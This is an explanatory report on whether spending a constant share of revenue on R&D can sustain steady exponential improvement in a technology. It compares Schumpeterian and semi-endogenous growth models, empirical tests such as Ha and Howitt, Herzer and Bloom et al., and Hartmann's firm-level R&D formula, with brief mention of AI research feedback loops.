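# Whether a constant share of revenue spent on R&D can sustain steady exponential improvement in a technology

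## The question and the equation behind it

Research and development (R&D) is the work by which an industry makes its products better or cheaper, and firms commonly budget for it as a percentage of their revenue. Some technologies have improved by about the same percentage every year for decades. The best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years, which Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, dates from 1971 to 2010. The question is whether spending a constant share of revenue on R&D can sustain this kind of improvement, much as reinvesting a constant share of the interest sustains the growth of an investment. This is a question for the economics of growth, and it has become a practical one for AI, where systems now do some of the research that produces their successors.

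### The comparison with compound interest

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) explains the investor's side with a parable. A friend who earns $100,000 a year buys a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and mistakes this for compounding. The friend's total earnings now rise by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000, which is still linear growth. Buying another $100 of bonds every year does not help much either, because the amount does not depend on income and would stay at $100 even after a $10,000 windfall. Growth becomes exponential when the friend regularly invests a fixed share of income. With $100,000 in bonds at 5% interest and 80% of the coupons reinvested, the holding grows by 0.8 × 5% = 4% a year. It doubles in about 18 years and reaches $1 million in about 59.

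This works because the millionth dollar earns the same interest as the first. At $1 million the bonds pay $50,000 a year and the investor reinvests $40,000, which is again 4% of the holding. Suppose instead that the interest rate halved each time the holding doubled. The bonds would then pay $5,000 a year however large the holding became, and the investor would add $4,000 a year. Growth would fall from 4% to 2% at $200,000 and to 0.4% at $1 million, which would take 225 years to reach, even though the investor still reinvested the same share of the interest. The parable also ignores inflation, so a reinvested dollar buys as much bond in year 50 as in year one. An industry that reinvests in research can't count on either condition, because later discoveries may take more effort than earlier ones and researchers may become more expensive.

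In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson objected that a loop of factors, each encouraging the next, need not produce accelerating growth, and that the post left out what even the simplest standard growth models contain. Yudkowsky agreed that the loop alone does not settle whether growth accelerates, because feeding a process back into itself makes it slower if returns fall off fast enough. We can therefore conclude little from the existence of a loop until we know how strong it is, and we need the growth models to work that out.

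### What a constant share buys

The technology level (A) measures how good or cheap a sector's product is, such as transistors per chip or computation per dollar. Revenue (V) is what the sector earns by selling that product. The R&D share (s) is the fraction of revenue that the sector spends on R&D, and a "constant reinvestment rate" means that s does not change. Research input (R) is the amount of research this spending buys. It equals R&D spending divided by the price of research, which is made up of salaries and the cost of equipment and computing.

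Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that research input grows at the rate of spending growth minus the rate at which input prices rise. If an industry's R&D spending rises 10% a year and its researchers and equipment become 4% more expensive each year, its research input grows roughly 6% a year. But input prices can be hard to measure. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues find that no existing price index fits, because computing gets cheaper quickly and wages do not.

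A constant share, a constant budget and a constant number of researchers are therefore different rules, though people often confuse them. For example, suppose an imaginary industry has revenue of $10 billion that doubles every decade. Each researcher, including equipment, initially costs $200,000 a year, and this cost rises by 25% a decade. Under each rule, the industry starts with 5,000 researchers.

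| Rule | R&D spending in years 0, 10 and 20 | R&D share | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share | $1bn, $2bn, $4bn | 10%, 10%, 10% | 5,000, 8,000, 12,800 |
| Constant budget | $1bn, $1bn, $1bn | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 5,000, 4,000, 3,200 |
| Constant number of researchers | $1bn, $1.25bn, $1.56bn | 10%, 6.25%, 3.9% | 5,000, 5,000, 5,000 |

The constant share buys far more research here than the constant budget, but only because revenue grows faster than the price of research. If revenue stayed at $10 billion, a constant 10% would buy 5,000 researchers, then 4,000, then 3,200, the same as the constant budget. A constant share fixes only the ratio of R&D spending to revenue, so the amount of research it buys can rise or fall.

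### The equation

Growth economists usually connect research input to progress with an equation of this form:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β), where R = sV ÷ (price of research)

The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed of progress, or how much the technology level rises per year. The constant δ (delta) stands for how productive research is in the field.

The crowding exponent λ (lambda) determines how much faster progress becomes when more people do research at the same time. If λ is one, doubling research input doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling research input raises the rate by only 41%, because researchers duplicate one another's work and lose time on coordination. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the stepping-on-toes effect.

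The difficulty exponent β (beta) expresses how fast research gets harder as technology advances, an effect Ord calls "fishing out" because the easiest discoveries are made first. Dividing both sides of the equation by A, as Jones does, shows that the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to R^λ · A^(−β). With β at zero, a research staff of fixed size delivers the same percentage improvement every year. With β at 0.5, the same staff delivers half that percentage once technology has improved fourfold, and with β at one, it does so once technology has doubled. When β is between zero and one, past discoveries still help, and a fixed staff adds more units of A each year than the year before, but these additions grow more slowly than A itself. When β is above one, the absolute additions shrink as well.

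The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research (r), is the number of times technology doubles in the long run for each doubling of research input. If r is two, doubling research input eventually doubles the technology twice.

Steady exponential growth means growth at a constant percentage rate, so that each doubling takes equally long. It requires R^λ to rise exactly as fast as A^β, which spending a constant share of revenue on R&D doesn't guarantee. The growth rate can fail to stay steady even in the seemingly most favorable case, where research never gets harder (β = 0) and crowding is absent (λ = 1). If technology in the imaginary industry starts out improving by 5% a year, a constant number of researchers keeps the rate at 5%, but a constant share of revenue funds a growing staff, which raises the rate to 8% in year 10 and 12.8% in year 20. For the constant share to produce a steady rate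 in this industry, research has to get harder by just the right amount.

Jones also assumes a constant research share, but it is a share of the population, so the result doesn't transfer directly to an industry's budget. Research input in that model grows as fast as the population. When an industry spends a fixed share of revenue on research, its research input grows as fast as the ratio of revenue to the price of research. That ratio can grow much faster or slower than the population, and its growth may depend on how well the technology is doing.

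### Fading, exponential and hyperbolic growth

To see what shapes of growth the equation allows, gather everything that does not depend on A into one number, k, and everything that does into one exponent, p:

dA/dt = k · A^p

If research input stays fixed, p is 1 − β. If a better technology increases research input, by raising revenue or by doing part of the research itself, p is larger. The exponent therefore measures loop strength, the combined effect of a technology's improvement on its further improvement. (Ord studies the same equation but calls the exponent r, which this report uses for λ/β.) Cunningham and colleagues also rearrange the condition by dividing the part of the loop that runs through research by β. The result differs from p but exceeds one exactly when p does.

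The following runs all start from A = 1 and an improvement rate of 10% a year. Only p differs.

| p | A in year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 19 | Length of the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 3.80 | 8.3, 11.7, 16.6 years |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 6.69 | 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 years |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 16.0 | 400 | 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 years |

When p is below one, technology improves without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling, so each doubling takes longer than the last. At p = 0 it grows in a straight line, like the bonds whose interest rate kept halving. When p is close to one, the growth rate falls very slowly. A table in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives growth with the thousandth power of time for p = 0.999. This eventually falls behind an exponential, though that may take a long time.

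Growth is exponential only if p is exactly one. Economists call this a knife-edge result because any departure from that value gives one of the other shapes.

With p above one, growth is hyperbolic. The percentage rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and in the run above A reaches infinity in year 20. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen to a real quantity. The usual view is that the equation may describe growth well for a long stretch and then stop applying. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give figures in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that show such a stretch in world population. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. They regard any acceleration of this kind as one part of an S-shaped curve, which flattens as the system approaches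 some physical limit.

The knife-edge matters less in practice than its name suggests if p is close to one. At p = 0.99, a technology that starts out improving at 10% a year is still improving at 8.7% a year after it has become a million times better. At p = 1.01, with the same starting rate, the equation takes a thousand years to reach infinity. Over the life of an actual industry, either case would look like steady exponential growth. The knife-edge is therefore a serious objection to the claim that growth will stay exponential forever, but a weak objection to the claim that it could do so for fifty years, unless there is reason to think that p is well away from one.

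In Ord's analysis, the division into fading, exponential and hyperbolic growth depends on the assumption that A enters as a power. If progress instead runs at A times the logarithm of A, growth outpaces every exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Whether growth counts as exponential also depends on the measure used. Chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Measurement error can also make the curves hard to tell apart. After five years, the runs above stand at 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78, so an error of 10% could hide which curve an industry is on.

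### What the reinvestment rate does

Davidson and colleagues illustrate the role of the reinvestment rate with a small example. Suppose 200 units of cumulative input produce 20 units of output. Reinvesting 10% of that output adds 2 units of input, so inputs grow by 1%. Once inputs have doubled to 400, another 1% takes 4 units, which requires an output of 40 at the same reinvestment rate. Growth therefore stays at 1% if and only if output doubles when inputs double.

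The reinvestment rate is 10% in each of the following cases. If the 400 units of input produce 80 units of output, 8 are reinvested and growth rises to 2%. If inputs double again to 800 and output reaches 320, 32 are reinvested and growth rises to 4%. But if the 400 units of input produce only 30 units of output, 3 are reinvested and growth falls to 0.75%.

Raising the rate to 20% would double the growth rate at each point, from 1% to 2% where output keeps pace with inputs and from 0.75% to 1.5% where it falls behind, but growth would still fade. In the equation, the share s multiplies research input, so it is part of k, and a higher share makes progress faster from any given starting point. The exponent p depends on how hard research gets and on how a better technology affects research input, not on s. Holding the share constant prevents changes in s from causing k to drift, but it cannot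 by itself make progress exponential if it would otherwise fade or accelerate.

### The positions in dispute

Some economists hold that spending a constant share of revenue is enough. This is the natural conclusion if proportional improvements do not get harder to find, which Jones describes as the basic hypothesis of "fully endogenous" growth models, in which growth comes entirely from within the economy. A constant research effort then sustains a constant growth rate, provided that effort is measured so that it does not grow with the economy.

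A rival school, including Jones, argues that a constant share is enough only while research input grows. They take β to be positive, so a fixed amount of research yields smaller and smaller percentage improvements. Long-run growth then depends on how fast research input can expand, which ultimately depends on population growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) supports this view with evidence from several industries, products and firms, where research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply.

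Even if research gets harder, the technology's own success may supply the growth in research input. Better products may bring in more revenue, and a constant share of more revenue pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy with two feedback loops, one in which higher output finances further research and one that runs through the technology itself. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a single AI company, where better models bring in money for more chips and data, and they consider it self-evident that this is already happening. Whether the strength of such a loop is below, near or above one depends on how strongly revenue responds to better technology and how fast research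 gets harder.

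## The case that a constant share is enough

The argument for a constant share starts from the assumption that research does not get harder as technology advances, so that β is zero. Paul Romer's growth model of 1990 and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's of 1992 both rest on it. Economists call these first-generation endogenous growth models. With β at zero, the equation for progress reduces to

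growth rate of A = δ · R^λ

so a fixed research force keeps the growth rate constant.

Aghion and Howitt get this result by assuming that each innovation improves a product by a fixed percentage, as Ha and Howitt (2006) explain in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*. If a laboratory makes one innovation a year and each improves its product by 5%, the twentieth is no harder to find than the first, even though it adds more in absolute terms because the product is already better. In Romer's model, progress consists of new kinds of products, and existing designs make new ones easier to invent.

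In a whole economy with a constant population, a fixed share of GDP pays for a roughly fixed number of researchers, because better technology raises GDP and wages by about the same percentage in the long run. Suppose a country spends 2% of GDP on R&D and its GDP doubles. Its R&D spending doubles too, but each researcher now costs twice as much, so the country employs as many researchers as before and technology keeps growing at the same rate. The imaginary industry in the previous section sped up because its revenue grew faster than the cost of its researchers, whereas here the two grow together. If the country raised its share from 2% to 3%, it would employ 50% more researchers. If λ is one, its growth rate would also be permanently 50% higher.

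Ha and Howitt make a version of the argument that is harder to dismiss. They accept that an innovation costs more as technology becomes more complex, but argue that researchers also get better equipment and become more productive, as other workers do, and that in the long run these gains offset the added complexity. On this view, later discoveries may well be harder to make with the old tools, but a constant share is enough as long as they take the same fraction of the economy's resources.

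### The scale effect

These models assume a constant population, but actual populations grow. In *Growth*, Jones (1998) uses a simplified version in which the growth rate equals δ · s · L, where s is the share of workers in research and L is the labour force. If the labour force doubles and the share stays the same, the growth rate doubles. If the population grows steadily, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Economists call this the scale effect.

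The scale effect arises because ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea does not prevent anyone else from using it. A carmaker has to design a model only once, however many cars it builds. A country twice the size therefore doesn't need a second design for each car, so its additional researchers can work on further improvements that benefit everyone.

Data from the late twentieth century contradict this prediction. According to Ha and Howitt, the number of American scientists and engineers in R&D has grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, while productivity growth averaged 1.4% a year between 1950 and 2000 and showed no upward trend. If growth had started at 1.4% and risen in proportion to the number of researchers, it would have reached 7%. Even with strong crowding (λ = 0.5), it would have passed 3%. Although Ha and Howitt argue that the R&D share matters,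 they think this evidence effectively refutes the first-generation models.

### Spreading research over more products

*Growth without Scale Effects* (Young 1998) keeps β at zero without this consequence. Young took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, who noticed in the 1930s that inventors often solve the same problem in quite different ways. Gilfillan counted 20 ways of guiding a piston rod in a 1901 book. A larger market makes it profitable to offer more such alternatives. Consumers benefit from the choice, but each alternative needs its own research to keep improving.

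In Young's model, a firm has to pay a fixed cost before it can sell anything, and this cost is higher for a better product. The firm chooses the quality at which a further 1% improvement would raise its cost and its sales by the same percentage. The number of customers does not affect this choice. When the market doubles, the chance of unusually high profits attracts new firms with their own products until those profits disappear. Total research then doubles but growth does not change, because there are twice as many firms, each selling as much as before and improving its product at the old rate.

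Pietro Peretto, Howitt and others developed similar models at about the same time, and Dinopoulos and Thompson (1998), in *Schumpeterian Growth without Scale Effects*, extended Young's to a growing population. Economists call this family Schumpeterian, after Joseph Schumpeter, who described growth as the replacement of old products by better ones. In the notation used so far, with Q as the number of products, the equation becomes

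growth rate of A = δ · (R/Q)^λ

so what counts is research per product. Suppose that researchers' pay rises in line with technology, so that a constant share of revenue buys research in proportion to sV/A. Suppose also that the number of products rises in proportion to V/A, the size of the economy after taking out the effect of better technology. Dividing one by the other leaves only s, and a constant share produces constant growth whether the economy expands because it has more people or because they are richer.

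For example, suppose an economy has 5,000 researchers working on 50 product lines, 100 to a line, and they improve each line by 5% a year. If the population and revenue both double while the cost of a researcher stays the same, a constant R&D share pays for 10,000 researchers. If the number of lines also doubles to 100, each still has 100 researchers and improves by 5% a year. With no new lines, each would have 200 researchers and improve by 10% a year (if λ is one).

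If revenue doubles because technology has doubled, and pay doubles too, the same share still pays for 5,000 researchers. The number of lines stays at 50, and the rate stays at 5%.

In Young's model, a proportional subsidy for innovation increases the number of products but not the growth rate. Dinopoulos and Thompson overturned some of Young's policy conclusions, and in the simplified version that Jones analyses, a higher research share permanently raises growth. A constant share can therefore sustain growth in all of these models, but whether a higher share would increase it depends on where the extra money goes.

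### Two conditions that must hold exactly

The repair works only if the number of products grows exactly in proportion to the economy. Jones tests this by letting the number of products rise as some power of the population. The table applies the same idea to the economy above after its population has quadrupled, giving it 20,000 researchers.

| Exponent on population | Product lines | Researchers per line | Improvement per year |
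|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 400 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 10% |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 400 | 50 | 2.5% |

If the exponent is below one, research per product keeps rising and the scale effect returns. If it is above one, research per product dwindles and improvement within each line eventually stops. β must also be exactly zero. Jones concludes that for most other combinations growth either explodes or ends up proportional to population growth, in which case a constant share isn't enough. Ha and Howitt call the pair of conditions a "double knife-edge", a term from a later paper by Jones.

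They reply that exactness is a virtue in a theory. A model with two parameters fixed in advance is easier to refute than one whose parameters can be chosen freely, and they argue that theirs has fitted the data at least as well. This is a fair point about how to compare theories, but it gives no reason to expect the conditions to hold. The first condition at least has a mechanism. If launching a product costs a fixed amount, a market twice as large has room for twice as many products. The case for β = 0 is weaker because it requires better tools to offset growing complexity exactly, and no one has shown why they should.

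Small departures from the required values may not matter much for a whole economy. If the exponent on population were 0.9 instead of one, a fourfold increase in population would raise the improvement rate in the example only from 5% to 5.7%. If β were 0.1, the growth rate would fall by 7% of its value each time technology doubled, and American productivity, growing at 1.4% a year, takes fifty years to double. Such a small change would be hard to detect in national statistics. But a technology that doubles every two years, as Moore's Law describes, would double 25 times in those fifty years. With β at 0.1 and constant research per product, its growth rate would have fallen by more than 80%. The assumption that research does not get harder therefore has to hold much more exactly for a fast-moving industry than for a national economy.

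### Tests on national economies

The two schools' predictions differ most clearly for a period when the number of researchers grows more and more slowly but R&D keeps its share of the economy. Schumpeterian models imply that growth will continue at the same rate. In the rival semi-endogenous models, β is above zero and growth should eventually slow. Ha and Howitt argue that the United States went through such a period between 1950 and 2000.

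American R&D spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP in every year from 1957 to 2000. The number of scientists and engineers doing R&D in the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain kept rising, but its annual growth rate fell by more than two-thirds. Productivity growth slowed until about 1975 and then recovered, with no overall trend. Ha and Howitt tested whether these measures move together over the long run. They found the one-to-one link between R&D spending and GDP that their Schumpeterian theory requires, but no reliable link between productivity and the number of researchers. They then fitted both their theory and the semi-endogenous theory to data ending in 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and forecast productivity up to 2000. The semi-endogenous model repeatedly forecast a slowdown that did not happen, while the Schumpeterian model was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons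 and had about half the average error.

This is good evidence that growth can stay steady for decades while research input grows more slowly, but weaker evidence that the R&D share sustained it. Because the share barely moved, a theory that ties growth to it forecasts roughly constant growth, as does a simple trend. When Ha and Howitt fitted the models to the whole period, the errors were 4.49 for the Schumpeterian model, 4.35 for the semi-endogenous model and 4.67 for a simple trend. They write that none of their tests is decisive.

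The result also depends on what counts as R&D. Military and space research made up more than half of the American total in some years. Without it, R&D rises steadily relative to GDP, and Ha and Howitt's estimated trend implies that the civilian share more than doubled between 1953 and 2000. By their own theory, productivity growth should then have risen. They concede that the trends would favour the semi-endogenous school if civilian R&D were the right measure, although their model still forecasts better than the semi-endogenous one on that measure. They include military research because much of the computer and aircraft industries grew out of it. That seems right, but it is harder to justify giving every military dollar the same weight as a civilian one.

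Other tests cover more countries and longer periods. Madsen (2008), in *Semi-Endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models*, used a century of data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and also found in favour of the Schumpeterian models. Saunoris and Payne (2011), in *An empirical note on R & D growth models with regional implications*, reached the same conclusion using American data for 1960 to 2007. Christopher Laincz and Peretto looked more directly at whether research per product stays constant. They used business establishments as a stand-in for products and argued that R&D workers per establishment had no trend between 1964 and 2001.

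Herzer's *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models* (2020) reviewed 17 such studies. Nine supported the Schumpeterian models and only one the semi-endogenous ones. Three favoured a hybrid in which products multiply more slowly than the economy grows. In the rest, the data either fitted none of the theories well or counted only against the semi-endogenous one. Herzer does not think this majority settles the matter, because every study had at least one serious flaw. Most measured knowledge by counting patents. If the stock of American patents were a good measure of technology, output per worker would have grown by 4.3% a year between 1980 and 2014, but it grew by 1.6%. Some studies, including Ha and Howitt's, filled gaps in their research data by interpolation, which can hide a real link between research and productivity.

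Several studies also relied on a statistical test of whether the R&D share fluctuates around a fixed level. Herzer found that the usual form of this test indicates a fixed level even for researchers' share of American employment, which roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993. The result reverses when the test takes into account four years of past changes instead of one.

Herzer ran a new test using actual counts of researchers in the United States and 19 other OECD countries from 1981 to 2014. Researchers rose as a share of employment in all of them, but productivity growth did not persistently increase in any. Productivity moved together with the number of researchers, as the semi-endogenous models require. This is a better test than most earlier ones because the research share changed substantially, but it covers only 34 years.

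Herzer's estimates pose problems for both schools. They imply a β of about 0.34 for the United States and 0.07 for the other countries. With the second value, a doubling of technology would reduce a growth rate of 2% only to about 1.9%, which is close to what the constant-share view needs. But the corresponding estimates of λ are 0.13 and 0.01. Doubling the number of researchers would then raise the growth rate by about 9% of its value in the United States and by less than 1% elsewhere, so the research share would have little influence on growth. Herzer also reports no support for either theory when research is measured by spending, adjusted for general inflation, instead of by the number of researchers. This is an important gap because the constant-share claim is about spending.

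Evidence from individual industries is thinner. Ha and Howitt cite a study by Marios Zachariadis in which American industries that spent a larger share of their output on R&D between 1963 and 1988 had faster productivity growth. But Herzer points out that a semi-endogenous model can produce the same pattern, since a temporary rise in the research share speeds up growth temporarily. *Accounting for Productivity Growth*, a study of several countries, found support for the Schumpeterian account in South African chemicals, machinery and transport equipment, and basic iron and steel, but not in other South African manufacturing sectors. So a constant share may be enough in some industries but not in others.

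### A formula for a single firm

Managers have a version of the constant-share argument that concerns revenue instead of technology. Marvin Patterson developed it in 1998 from data on new products at Hewlett-Packard, and Hartmann extended it in *Linking R&D Spending to Revenue Growth* (2003), after retiring from Xerox. The central quantity is the gain, which is the lifetime revenue a firm earns from its new products for each dollar it spent developing them.

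Suppose that revenue arrives T years after the R&D spending behind it. This year's revenue then equals the gain times the R&D spending of T years ago, and that spending was a share s of revenue at the time. Over T years, revenue has therefore multiplied by the gain times s. If g is the annual growth rate of revenue, this means that

gain × s = (1 + g)^T

Spending and revenue are both spread over several years, but Hartmann found the formula accurate enough for most purposes if T is an average. The article applies the model to two large multinational firms in similar businesses.

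| Firm | Gain | R&D share | Gain × share | T in years | Revenue growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.5 | 6.7% | 1.44 | 7.0 | 5.4% |
| B, 1980s | 23.0 | 10.4% | 2.39 | 5.5 | 17% |
| B, 1990s | 23.0 | 7.1% | 1.63 | 5.5 | 9% |

The two gains are nearly equal, so the difference in growth comes from firm B's larger R&D share and shorter delay. Firm A would stop growing if it cut its share to 4.7%, where the gain times the share equals one and new products only replace the revenue from old ones going out of use. In one of Hartmann's simulations, firm A's R&D share rises to 9%, and its growth rate climbs to 10% over about eight years.

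The formula produces steady exponential growth because it treats the gain as constant, so every R&D dollar earns the same revenue however many the firm has already spent, just as every bond in the parable pays the same interest. Hartmann declines to defend the assumption that R&D drives revenue. The good fit to the two firms doesn't support it either, because Hartmann chose the gain to make the simulated revenue match the actual figures. Any firm that grows at 5.4% a year with an R&D share of 6.7% and a seven-year delay will appear to have a gain of about 21.5, even if its growth comes entirely from a booming market.

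Revenue may also drive R&D spending, rather than the reverse. *Planning Your Firm's R&D Investment* (Hartmann, Myers and Rosenbloom, 2006) describes how Xerox set its R&D budget in the 1990s. Managers kept R&D's share of revenue roughly constant and usually tied increases to the revenue they expected the following year. The article also estimates that the gains from R&D changed over two decades. They fell at Xerox and Canon, perhaps because copiers and printers had become standard goods, and rose at Hewlett-Packard with the success of its desktop printers. At IBM they dropped sharply in the late 1980s and later recovered.

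The formula is even harder to apply to a whole sector. Hartmann and colleagues note that the gain reflects the size of the market and a firm's ability to take customers from its competitors. One firm can grow for years by taking customers from the others, but the sector as a whole cannot. For example, two firms might share a market of $10 billion a year and each spend 10% of their revenue on R&D. If customers' total spending stays the same, the sector's gain is 10, gain times share is one, and revenue does not grow. If both firms double their R&D share to win each other's customers, the sector's gain falls to 5 and its revenue still does not grow, however much the products improve. A constant share can make a sector's revenue grow only if better products lead customers to spend more in total.

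## The case that research input must keep growing

If research gets harder as technology advances, only a growing research effort can keep the rate of progress steady. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, added this increasing difficulty to Romer's model after arguing that data from industrial countries contradict the scale effect. Growth in the modified model still comes from R&D, but its long-run rate depends only on quantities that economists usually take as given, including population growth. Economists therefore call the theory semi-endogenous.

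### How fast research has to grow

Steady exponential growth, as the first section explained, requires R^λ to rise exactly as fast as A^β. If research input grows at the rate g_R and technology at the rate g_A, then R^λ grows at λ · g_R and A^β at β · g_A. Setting the two equal gives

g_A = (λ/β) · g_R = r · g_R

so technology grows at the returns to research times the growth of research input. If r is one third, research input has to grow 3% a year to sustain technological growth of 1%. John Fernald and Charles Jones apply the formula to American data in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014). They put productivity growth at 1.61% a year and the growth of research at 4.2%, which implies an r of 0.38.

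In this theory, any positive β leads to a steady rate of technological growth, as long as research input itself grows at a steady rate. If technology grows faster than r · g_R, research difficulty rises faster than research input can compensate for, and growth slows. If it grows more slowly, research input more than compensates for the rising difficulty, and growth speeds up.

But something must then make research input grow exponentially. For a whole economy, Jones attributes this growth to population growth. This could be criticized as replacing one convenient assumption with another, but Jones replies that population growth is a historical fact. Jones also argues that people, like dividing cells, reproduce in proportion to their numbers, whereas nothing similar holds for ideas or machines. This explains why populations can grow exponentially, but not why they should continue to. Jones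 also considers what happens if population growth slows or turns negative.

Better education is unlikely to substitute for more people. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive, 20 years make them more than two and a half times as productive. But the next generation also gets 20 years of schooling and ends up no more productive than the last. Education could produce lasting growth only if children whose parents have twice as much knowledge and skill learned twice as much per hour of school, and Jones sees essentially no evidence for that.

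An industry has more room than a whole economy because it can draw people and money from elsewhere. If it spends a constant share of its revenue on research, its steady rate of progress is

g_A = r · (growth of revenue − growth of the price of research)

The share s does not appear in this formula. In the imaginary industry of the first section, revenue doubles every decade and the cost of a researcher rises by 25%, so a constant share makes research input grow by about 4.7% a year. Technology eventually grows by 4.7% a year if r is one, and by 1.6% if r is one third. If revenue rose only as fast as the cost of researchers, progress would slow toward zero whatever share the industry spent.

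### What a higher share buys

Economists distinguish growth effects, which permanently change the growth rate, from level effects, which leave technology permanently better than it would otherwise have been but growing at the old rate. In semi-endogenous theory, a higher R&D share has only a level effect.

In an economy where λ is 1, β is 3 and research input grows 3% a year, technology improves by 1% a year. If the government doubles the share of people in research overnight, research input doubles and technology initially improves by 2% a year. But faster progress makes research get harder more quickly, while research input goes back to growing at 3% a year.

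| Years after the doubling | Growth of technology | Technology compared with no doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | the same |
| 10 | 1.6% | 8% better |
| 25 | 1.3% | 15% better |
| 50 | 1.1% | 21% better |
| 100 | 1.0% | 25% better |

The advantage eventually levels off at 26%, because doubling research input multiplies the level of technology by 2^r, and r is one third here. If β were zero and the number of researchers did not grow, the doubling would have permanently raised growth from 1% to 2%.

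How long the temporary boost lasts depends heavily on β. Jones gives a formula for the time growth takes to move halfway back to its long-run rate. In this example, growth starts at 2% and the long-run rate is 1%, so the halfway point is 1.5%. Reaching it takes 14 years if β is 3 and 203 years if β is 0.2. In the second case, a government that doubled its research share could reasonably regard the faster growth as permanent.

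The two-century figure applies only to a slow-moving technology, however. If the long-run rate is 35% a year, roughly that of Moore's Law, the same formula gives less than six years even with a β of 0.2. Doubling the share would eventually make this technology 32 times better than it would have been, which is five doublings, or about ten years of progress at the usual pace. The technology would stay about ten years ahead of its old path but improve no faster than before.

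### If research input stops growing

With a fixed research input, the growth rate falls by β percent for every 1% that technology improves. The decline is therefore fast at first and becomes slower as progress slows. If growth starts at g₀, the rate after t years is

g(t) = g₀ ÷ (1 + β · g₀ · t)

so it halves after 1 ÷ (β · g₀) years. The following table compares a technology like computer chips with one like the productivity of a whole economy. (The rates are continuously compounded, so 35% a year means a doubling every two years.)

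| | β = 0.2, g₀ = 35% | β = 3.1, g₀ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Growth after 10 years | 21% | 0.76% |
| Growth after 50 years | 8% | 0.39% |
| Improvement over 50 years | 1,800-fold | 1.35-fold |
| Improvement if growth had stayed steady | 40 million-fold | 1.65-fold |

The first technology's growth rate halves in 14 years and the second's in 32, even though the first has a much smaller β. The halving time depends on β multiplied by the growth rate, because a fast-moving technology uses up its easy improvements sooner.

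With a small β, improvement can look exponential for a decade, but only if it is also fairly slow. If β is 0.2 and growth starts at 5% a year, growth is still 4.5% after ten years. The technology has then improved 1.61-fold, compared with 1.65-fold under steady growth, and few measurements are good enough to show the difference. If growth starts at 35% a year, the technology is 14 times better after ten years instead of 33 times, a gap that even a rough measurement should reveal. After three years, though, it is only about 10% below the level steady growth would have reached.

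### Steady growth with a rising research share

This theory seems to fit the American record badly. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, points out that income per person grew by about 1.8% a year for 125 years, with no clear trend in the rate. Meanwhile, the share of workers in research roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than 0.75%, and people stayed in school much longer. Growth should have accelerated permanently if β is zero, or risen and then fallen back if β is positive, but neither happened.

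Jones's solution is that the share kept rising. Each increase temporarily boosts growth, and a steady series of increases produces a constant growth rate higher than the economy can sustain. Jones calls this a constant growth path to distinguish it from balanced growth, in which the shares stay fixed. This path must eventually end because the share of workers doing research cannot exceed 100%.

In a later, rougher calculation, Jones divides up the 2% a year by which American GDP per person has grown since 1950:

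| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

New ideas account for the last two rows, which total one percentage point. If the research share stopped rising, only the 0.3 points from population growth would continue in the long run. With a β of 3, the contribution from ideas would take about 29 years to fall halfway to that level, from 1% to 0.67%. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, likewise calls the forces other than population growth inherently temporary.

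The split between the last two rows is uncertain because the data give only the contribution of ideas, which isn't enough to determine both the returns to research and the growth of the research share. Jones assumes an r of one third and calculates the rest. Official figures probably also undercount research, because most of the R&D they record is in manufacturing and they usually leave out the work of starting a new firm. A constant undercount would not affect the measured growth of research, but if the statistics have come to cover more of the research that people were already doing, they overstate that growth.

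The two schools also disagree about which share matters. Ha and Howitt look at R&D spending as a share of American GDP, which barely moved between 1957 and 2000, while Jones looks at the share of people working in research, which rose. Whether the steady growth of that period is evidence for a constant share or a rising one therefore depends on the measure. The semi-endogenous model predicted a slowdown that had not appeared by 2000, when Ha and Howitt's data end, but Jones mentions that productivity growth has been slower since about 2003. This could be a delayed effect of slower growth in research, but it could also have many other causes, and a theory with such long delays is hard to refute with fifty years of data.

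### Measuring how much harder research gets

National statistics combine thousands of technologies, and a country's productivity depends partly on ideas from abroad. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at individual products and firms. For each, they calculated research productivity, the growth rate of the technology divided by research input. This ratio stays constant if β is zero and there is no crowding, and it falls if research gets harder.

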